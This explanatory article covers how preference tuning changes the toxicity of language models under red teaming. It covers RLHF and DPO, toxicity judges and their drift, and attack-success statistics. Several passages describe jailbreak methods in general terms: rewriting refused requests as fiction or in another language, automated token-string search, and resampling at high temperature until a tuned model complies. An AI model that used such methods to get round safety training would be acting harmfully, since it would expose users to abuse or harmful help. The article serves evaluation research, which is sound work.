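# How preference tuning changes the rate of toxic outputs under red teaming

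## Base models, preference tuning and red teaming

Developers make a base model by training a large language model to predict text. They train it on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the web, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Few people use base models directly. The assistants behind products such as ChatGPT are base models that have been trained further. A central part of that training is preference tuning, in which developers train the model on judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that has been through preference tuning is called a tuned model.

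Base models produce abuse fairly easily, and one early purpose of preference tuning was to reduce it. Red teaming tests whether the reduction holds when someone deliberately tries to elicit abuse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs, either manually or automatically. A model that is civil in ordinary use may still produce abuse when probed this way. The apparent size of the improvement also depends on how researchers set up the base model for the comparison.

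### What a base model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program draws one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. During training, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. This objective doesn't distinguish civil text from abusive text, so a model that predicts well assigns a high probability to abuse in contexts where web text usually continues with abuse.

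Web text used for pretraining contains enough toxic material for base models to learn from. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to score the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model. They found that 4.3% of the documents had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the same corpus. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Omni to label three million pages. It labelled 4.1% as toxic in Common Crawl, a broad archive of the web, and 2.1% and 3.9% in the filtered collections C4 and FineWeb. The two studies' figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the second also counted pornography, guides to crime and encouragement of self-harm as toxic. Pages toxic for hate or violence made up only 0.2 to 0.3%.

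Gehman and colleagues also tested whether the training text causes the behaviour. They trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic web documents, then had each version write 25 passages without a prompt. The chance that at least one passage was toxic was 33% for the original model, 93% after training on toxic documents and 9% after training on non-toxic ones. When given toxic prompts, the version trained further on non-toxic documents still produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 59% of prompts, compared with 88% for the original model.

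Much of the toxicity therefore depends on the prompt, which need not be rude. Some of the innocuous openings that led every model to produce abuse merely contained an opening quotation mark, or broke off after words like "full of", where an insult is one ordinary continuation. Mendu and colleagues gave six newer base models more than ten thousand openings taken from web pages. The resulting passage was toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, and 12% of the time when the opening was harmless or only discussed a harmful subject. The 76% figure is a little high as a measure of what the models themselves wrote, because the judge read the opening and continuation together.

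### From base model to assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the output of a base model with that of an assistant. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of news and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

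Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of that difference. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on them, scoring the model only on the tokens of the answer. They wrap each message in a chat template, special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for SFT when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard. SFT trains the model only on answers to imitate and includes no examples of answers to avoid.

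Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected preference pairs by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers seeking help chose the more helpful answer, while those red teaming chose the more harmful one, which let them keep steering the conversation toward harm. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

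In an invented example of a red-teaming pair, a user asks for a joke about a neighbour's foreign accent. Answer A mocks the neighbour, while answer B declines to mock the accent and offers a joke about thin walls instead. A worker marks A as more harmful, so the developers store the prompt $x$ with B as the preferred answer $y_w$ and A as the dispreferred answer $y_l$.

The pair first goes into training a reward model, a language model with an altered last layer, so that it returns a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$; $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer:

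$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising this loss, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

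$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the sneer (A) at 0.4 and the polite answer (B) at 0.1. The difference is −0.3, so the formula gives B a 43% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.85. After training, the scores might be −1.0 and 1.2, which gives B a 90% chance and a loss of 0.11.

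Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives people saw" and does not guarantee that the answer is harmless. The scores are also noisy. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choice correctly for about 72% of pairs from the labellers who had supplied their training data, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (73%).

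Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model itself, by maximising

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. This stage needs only prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ because the model in training generates the answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the current model's answers, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model.

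This stage does not use the labelled pair. The model writes new answers to prompts like the one about the neighbour, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Sneers that no worker read also become rarer, provided the reward model scores them as it scored A. The penalty limits these changes by subtracting more from an answer's score the more likely the answer has become. If a polite answer scores 1.2 and has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, which leaves 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

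Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which ties the reward of an answer to the ratio between its probabilities after and before tuning. Rafailov and colleagues put that ratio where the score used to be, and trained the language model on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

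Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the ratio for answer $y$, and the other symbols mean the same as before. At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69, the same as for a 50–50 guess. If training makes B three times as likely as at the start and A one fifth as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for the pair falls to 0.57. Each update acts to raise the probability of B and lower that of A, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

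The DPO loss depends only on the gap between answers A and B, and in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with A's falling further. Lambert calls this preference displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be ones that nobody compared. Lambert says the practical effect is not well understood. For toxicity, it means that DPO can make the labelled sneer rarer without determining what the model will write instead.

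Some studies depart from the textbook order. Bai and colleagues had no separate SFT stage and started from a model that had already learned the style of a set of sample dialogues. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used the preferred answer in each pair for SFT, so answer B would be first a text to copy and then the winner of a comparison.

Rejection sampling is a cruder use of the same reward model. The model draws several answers, the reward model scores them, and only the best are kept. In training, the model then goes through another round of SFT on those answers. Rejection sampling can also run each time the model answers, without changing its parameters. Ganguli and colleagues drew sixteen answers at each turn and showed their red teamers only the two that scored as least harmful. If half of a model's answers to a prompt were abusive and the scores were always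 right, red teamers would see only abusive answers when all sixteen were abusive, about once in 65,000 turns. But scores are sometimes wrong, and a prompt that makes the reward model score abusive answers as harmless can defeat the filter however many answers are drawn.

By 2026, these steps are part of a longer process. The Tülu 3 recipe, according to Lambert, starts with about a million SFT examples, followed by about a million preference pairs and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some newer recipes train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. In most popular public datasets, a strong language model now picks the preferred answer. For Olmo 3, also an open model, the preferred answers come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small one. A comparison of a company's base model with its released assistant therefore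 measures the combined effect of all the training between them. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers need the SFT model from the middle of the process.

### Ways of provoking a model

Fixed-prompt tests are the simplest to run, but they count as red teaming only in a loose sense, because the prompts stay the same however the model responds. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, split equally among four ranges of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Anyone can repeat such a test, and every model gets the same prompts. However, testers can't adapt the prompts to probe a weakness specific to one model.

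In human red teaming, the tester reads each reply and decides what to try next, as the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study did in open-ended conversations. The result therefore depends on the testers' skill and patience as well as on the model.

Automated search replaces the person with a program that proposes prompts, has a judge (a classifier or another language model) score the outputs, and builds on whatever worked. The prompts may come from a second language model, which writes them like ordinary messages, or from a search over tokens, which can produce gibberish. Gehman and colleagues mention earlier work that found nonsensical strings able to trigger toxic text in GPT-2. Because a program can make many attempts with little effort, the reported result has to include the number of attempts.

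To jailbreak a model, people or programs take a harmful request that it would normally refuse and rewrite it, for example as fiction or in another language, until the model complies. The usual measure is harmful compliance, meaning usable help with the request, so polite instructions for a crime count in full even if they contain no abusive language. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it has few refusals for a jailbreak to get around.

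### Giving a base model a dialogue to continue

Conversations and jailbreaks need a model that replies, and a base model may not. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A request for an insult could as easily lead to five more requests for insults, or a forum moderator's warning. Researchers therefore give the base model a prefix, which is the opening of a transcript between a person and an assistant. They then add the attacker's message and let the model continue where the assistant would speak.

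The wording of that prefix affects the result. To choose one for GPT-3, two of the InstructGPT researchers held a "prefix-finding competition", as Ouyang and colleagues call it. Each spent an hour with the model and proposed two candidates, and they chose the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Ganguli and colleagues used one sample conversation for what they call the plain model, and fourteen samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour for a "prompted" version, which they classed as a safety measure in its own right. The two versions do not differ in preference tuning, and either could serve as the baseline for measuring its effect.

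A prefix of courteous replies will probably make the base model's output less toxic, which would understate the improvement from tuning. Without a prefix, much of the output will not address the request, and a judge looking for harmful compliance will mark it safe even when the text is vile. Sentence-completion tests avoid this problem for the base model but create a mismatch for the assistant, which has learned to answer messages and may finish the sentence, comment on it or decline. Starting the comparison from the SFT model removes most of the mismatch because both models then use the same chat template. However, SFT has already trained the model on polite answers, so part of any fall in toxicity may have happened before the measurement begins.

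## What counts as a toxic output, and who decides

Researchers need a judge to decide whether each output counts as toxic, and judges use different criteria. A classifier trained on rude comments responds to wording, while a grader built for jailbreak research ignores tone and checks whether the answer would help someone do harm. Preference tuning could lower a model's rate of toxic outputs on one measure and barely change it on the other.

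### Abuse, hate speech and harmful compliance

A toxic output is text that is abusive, hateful or demeaning in itself. Hate speech is a narrower category, which Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues define in *Learning from the Worst* (2020) as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Insults directed at one user for typing slowly would be toxic but not hate speech. When their annotators made hateful sentences non-hateful with as few changes as possible, a common edit was to replace the target, for example "black people" with "the local council". The researchers also treated men, white people and heterosexuals as out of scope, so abuse of these groups does not count as hate under their labels.

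Harmful compliance, meaning usable help with a harmful request, can be polite. A response can also contain toxic language without answering the request, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reply opened with a villain's laugh and some swearing, promised to help, and then only broke the question into fragments, giving the attacker no new information. OpenAI's moderation classifier and a GPT-4 grader both counted this reply as a complete success for the attacker.

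Souly and colleagues also tested how well a moderation classifier measures compliance. They hired five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak attempts, rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1, and used the median as the correct score. On answers that people had rated above zero, the classifier was off by 0.76 on average, so it failed to flag most of them.

Quotation can cause errors in the other direction. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A refusal that repeats a slur to reject it only mentions the slur, as does much counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful speech). *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and rebuttals written by human experts. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the rebuttals and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4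 did better, at 9% and 20%, though the margins of error ranged from five to nine percentage points. Tuned models refuse far more often than base models, so mistakes about quoted slurs will probably count mostly against tuned models.

A threat spoken by a novel's villain is abusive dialogue but may be acceptable as fiction, and there is no agreed rule for such cases. *Clio* (2024), an Anthropic study of how people use its models, found that the company's safety classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But fiction can also contain real instructions, and JailbreakRadar, one of the graders that Mu tested, counts fictionalised content as a successful attack if it makes useful progress towards the request. A language-model judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a written policy that exempts academic discussion, quotation for analysis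 and genuine questions. These exemptions don't mention novels, so the judge has to classify the villain's threat without a specific rule.

Implied abuse may contain no offensive words. *FFT* (2023), a set of safety tests for language models, separates toxic wording from toxicity that appears only in context, as when a user writes that some minority should be expelled from the country and the model replies "Absolutely". Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that Perspective missed about 97% of the implicitly abusive answers from GPT-3.5 that human annotators had marked as toxic. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that all five under-detected implicit hate and over-flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs.

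These misses could make preference tuning look more effective than it is. According to *FFT*, alignment training can typically reduce openly toxic language. If tuning removes swearing but leaves insinuation, a judge that relies on wording will record a larger drop in toxicity than a careful reader would.

### Human raters and classifiers

Automatic judges are meant to reproduce labels that people provide, and people disagree most about the subtle cases. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.815 in their second round of data collection. It fell to 0.55 in the third, when annotators modelled their entries on real hateful content from the web and more of the abuse was implicit. Raters' identity also had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled identity-related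 comments, according to research listed by Perspective API.

Detoxify is a widely used open alternative to Perspective. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the documentation for one of Detoxify's models, describes training on comments from Wikipedia and a news-comment platform. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, had released these comments for public competitions, and up to ten annotators rated each one. Unitary warns that the model will probably score a comment containing swearing or insulting words as toxic, whatever the author's intent. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, by Detoxify's makers, gives the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay". An assistant that matches a frustrated user's casual language could therefore be scored as toxic without abusing anyone.

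Vidgen and colleagues trained the Dynabench hate-speech classifier over four rounds, using about 41,000 entries. In each round, annotators wrote text intended to fool the current classifier, and the researchers retrained it on the results. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech detectors, rose from 60% to 95%. This process makes the classifier harder to fool than one trained once on social-media posts, but it still uses a narrow definition of hate speech. It is not meant to flag personal insults unrelated to group identity, so an output can score low and still be insulting.

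Reward models can also serve as judges, but their scores are only relative, so researchers must choose a cut-off to calculate a rate of toxic outputs. A reward model trained to prefer helpful answers may also give a low score to a harmless but unhelpful answer. The more serious problem arises when developers tune a model to raise a reward model's score and then grade it with the same reward model. The tuned model will almost certainly score higher than its base model, including on answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A separate judge can expose those errors if its training labels came from a different source.

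### Graders for harmful compliance

StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, uses a language model to read both the forbidden request and the answer. The grader first writes out its reasoning and then gives three marks. One records whether the answer was a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no). The other two rate how specific and how convincing the answer was, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

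$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A non-refusing answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores $(0.75+1)/2 = 0.875$. Refusals score 0, as do answers that comply but offer nothing of substance.

Earlier jailbreak studies often searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a success. Compared with the human ratings, this method overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The error would be even larger for a base model. A continuation that turns into an unrelated news story contains no refusal phrase, so the search would count it as a successful attack.

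Better graders still differ in how closely they match human judgement. Mu tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers, 730 in all. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and marks the answer to each, came closest to the human labels, agreeing with 92% of them on one set and 95% on the other. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, scored lowest on the first set on a combined measure of precision and recall. On the second set, which contained no refusals, about 35% of the answers it rated successful were failures according to the human labels. The team that made JADES also made the first set, which may have given it an advantage there, but it still did best on the second set, which came from the makers of a rival grader.

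None of these graders measures abuse. A study that replaces Perspective with StrongREJECT measures how much a model helps with harmful requests instead of how often it is abusive.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Many published toxicity rates for base models follow the procedure that Gehman and colleagues set up for RealToxicityPrompts. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, sampled equally from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They also scored the two halves separately with Perspective, and a cut-off of 0.5 gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Toxicity was usually confined to one half of a sentence, so a non-toxic prompt might come from a sentence that ended in abuse. Toxic sentences are rare online, and the equal sampling deliberately over-represents them, so a toxicity rate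 on this set is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet abuse.

For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one without the prompt. Gehman and colleagues reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. For GPT-3, expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on the rest, and toxicity probability was 87% and 50%, respectively.

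The researchers checked Perspective against their own judgement on 100 human-written web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 passages, and the second figure is the one needed for grading language models.

Later users changed the procedure. HELM, a public benchmark that compares many language models, used 1,000 of the prompts with five continuations each, and mainly reported the fraction of continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that HELM also counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five, so a model that gave the same toxic continuation five times would score 0.2 instead of 1. This favours models whose answers vary little, whether or not they are less abusive.

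### What a Perspective score measures

Jigsaw built Perspective to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective also scores attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but most figures in the language-model literature use only the toxicity score.

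In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found problems at every stage. The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the annotation scheme let raters apply the label for either reason alone. An impolite comment that nobody would leave over could therefore enter the training data as toxic. This mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data equally, since the scale that Unitary reproduces from the competitions keeps both conditions in its wording. The premise that toxic comments make people leave is also doubtful. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social-media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

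Perspective also scores text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so it would give "Absolutely" the same score after a hateful proposal as after a harmless one. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. This hardly matters for RealToxicityPrompts, where 20 tokens normally fit within the limit. But assistants often write several paragraphs, and a response that opened with a courteous disclaimer and turned abusive in the third paragraph could pass as clean.

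The score is also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability, reasoning that Jigsaw had calibrated it. According to Jigsaw guidance quoted in a GitHub discussion about Detoxify, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that the scores correspond neither to how common toxicity is nor to how far annotators agree, because Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Toxicity is much rarer in ordinary text, so a score of 0.5 should correspond to a much lower chance that an ordinary text is toxic.

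Every rate then depends on the cut-off. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, while the GitHub discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 either lowers the toxicity rate of the same outputs or leaves it unchanged.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without giving users version numbers and did not announce every update. To test how this affected published results, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023 and compared the new scores with those from 2020. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of prompts labelled toxic, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, work out to a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

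Many of the score changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about an Indonesian football club dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts with obscene compound words, which the older version had passed, scored above 0.5 with the newer one. The newer version was probably more accurate on these examples, but using it to score only one side of a comparison still makes the comparison invalid.

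The scores of models' continuations changed too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023), a summary of the same work, reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was unchanged. How researchers sort the prompts also matters. The figures fell when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations but kept the old division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. They rose again, especially for toxic prompts, when the researchers also sorted the prompts by their new scores, presumably because the prompts that the newer version still labelled toxic were the harsher ones.

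They then rescored HELM's 37 models, less than six months after the benchmark's launch. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 of them, but this produced 24 changes of rank, because models whose scores stayed the same moved as others passed them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd (1st is the least toxic) as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, but the ranking became unreliable further down, where small differences separated many models.

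Pozzobon and colleagues' work on methods for reducing toxicity comes closest to the problem of comparing old and new models. UDDIA, a recent method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring a few months later gave 23.6%. Its creators had taken the figures for competing methods from an older paper instead of rescoring those methods' outputs. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with one version of Perspective, UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods than it had in the published results.

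### Comparing an old base model with a new tuned one

Suppose a developer reports that a new tuned model has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.62 on toxic prompts, and compares this with the 0.75 published for GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2023, rescoring GPT-3's text with Perspective produced the same 0.13 drop without any tuning. A much larger gap would be harder to attribute to changes in scoring alone, but its size would still be uncertain because later updates to Perspective may have shifted the scores again.

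Researchers can make the base and tuned models' toxicity rates comparable by scoring both sets of outputs together, with the same judge, cut-off and division of prompts. This is possible for GPT-3 because Gehman and colleagues published their models' continuations. If nobody kept the old outputs, researchers have to run the base model again, and they cannot correct the old figure if the developer has withdrawn that model.

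Perspective itself will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. To preserve a reference point, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores with record identifiers and dates, but without the texts. The release includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can still sort its prompts by these scores. It doesn't cover new model outputs, which can get Perspective scores only if someone scores them before the service closes.

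Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open classifier and run it on both old and new outputs, but they have to record exactly which copy they used, because Unitary warns that the Detoxify models on one popular download site give different results from its own library. Using a fixed copy doesn't remove the classifier's errors. Detoxify will still penalise a refusal that quotes a slur, so people need to read a sample of each model's outputs before anyone attributes the whole difference to tuning.

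## What a toxicity rate measures

Attack success rates can measure different things even when the same judge scores both models. A rate of 30% might mean that 30% of all answers were harmful, or that 30% of prompts led to at least one harmful answer in fifty attempts. Preference tuning can appear to have a large or small effect depending on which rate the researchers used.

### The probability behind the percentage

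*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. It compares this rate with the survival rate in a drug trial, which matters mainly for what it implies about future patients. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but the paper describes well-cited jailbreak studies that make comparisons of that kind.

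Four things define the probability. The goals are the harmful requests the test is supposed to represent. The attack conditions are what the attacker knows and may do, and the model's settings. The success criterion defines what counts as a harmful answer, and the judge only approximates it. The counting rule turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. The rate is normally a share of goals, not attacks, so a program that tries 500 versions of one request adds one success or failure to the total.

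Poorly chosen prompts can raise a well-behaved model's toxicity rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break the OpenAI policy behind the category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A tuned model gets a worse score for answering such questions helpfully, while a base model that wanders off the subject may not.

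### One answer or fifty

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single sampled answer to prompt $i$ is toxic. For a test with $n$ prompts and $K$ independent answers to each, the two main rates are

$$\text{one-shot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{at-least-once} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]$$

The term $(1-p_i)^K$ is the chance that all $K$ answers are clean. The toxicity probability that Gehman and colleagues reported is an at-least-once rate with $K = 25$. Their other measure, expected maximum toxicity, uses the judge's scores without a cut-off:

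$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k=1,\dots,K} t(y_{i,k})\Big]$$

The toxicity score $t(y_{i,k})$ of the $k$-th answer to prompt $i$ ranges from 0 to 1. If every answer scored 0.45, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.45, but the at-least-once rate at a cut-off of 0.5 would be zero.

*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual assistant, warns that both measures rise with $K$. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual toxicity test, uses 10 answers per prompt, so its figures would be lower than figures from 25 answers for the same model. Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes "toxicity probability" as an average score across outputs, so its 98% for Gemma 7B on toxic prompts is not comparable with Gehman and colleagues' figures.

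The number of attempts per prompt matters more for some models than for others. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of a toxic answer on every prompt, while model B always gives a toxic answer on 2% of prompts and never does on the rest. Model C is in between, with probabilities that average 2% but are very close to zero on most prompts and much higher on a few. For the last column below, suppose also that toxic answers score 0.8 and clean ones 0.1.

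| Model | One-shot rate | At least once in 25 | At least once in 50 | Expected maximum toxicity, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2% on every prompt | 2% | 40% | 64% | 0.55 |
| B: certain on 2% of prompts, never on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.11 |
| C: varies between prompts | 2% | 17% | 22% | 0.25 |

Someone who asks once is equally likely, on average, to get abuse from any of the three models. But an attacker who can keep regenerating responses will get abuse from A on most prompts and from B on almost none.

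Model C's probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 4.9. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to predict how attack success grows with the number of attempts, $K$. When $K$ is large, the share of prompts that have never produced a harmful answer shrinks roughly as $K^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the first parameter. For model C, ten times as many attempts would therefore produce a harmful answer for only about a fifth of the remaining prompts. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

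Real tuned models seem to be closer to C than to either extreme. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four of them 876 harmful requests and collected 20 answers to each, across four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens; at zero it always picks the most likely one. Most requests got the same verdict all 20 times, but for 18 to 28%, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise reports that many queries have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a given unwanted behaviour.

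The way toxic answers are counted can hide most of the effect of tuning. If tuning cut the chance of a toxic answer from 30% to 2% on every prompt, the rate for single answers would fall fifteenfold, but the chance of at least one toxic answer in 50 would fall only from practically 100% to 64%. A report that gave only one of these comparisons would leave out something important.

### Resampling Llama 2

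Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a tuned model from Meta. Varying the sampling settings succeeded on 89% of prompts, while an automated search for a string of tokens to add to the request succeeded on 31%. But the first attack drew 392 answers per prompt, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The token search produced only one answer per prompt. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

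Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 100 prompts, with 49 answers at every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries. The 13B model's one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while its at-least-once rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above. These changes cancel out in the one-shot rate, but not in the at-least-once rate over 49 tries. The pattern was less clear for the smaller 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

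They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' study, unaltered, and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0. The at-least-once rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6. Repeatedly sampling answers to the unaltered prompts was therefore about as effective as the best jailbreak, although the two studies used different judges.

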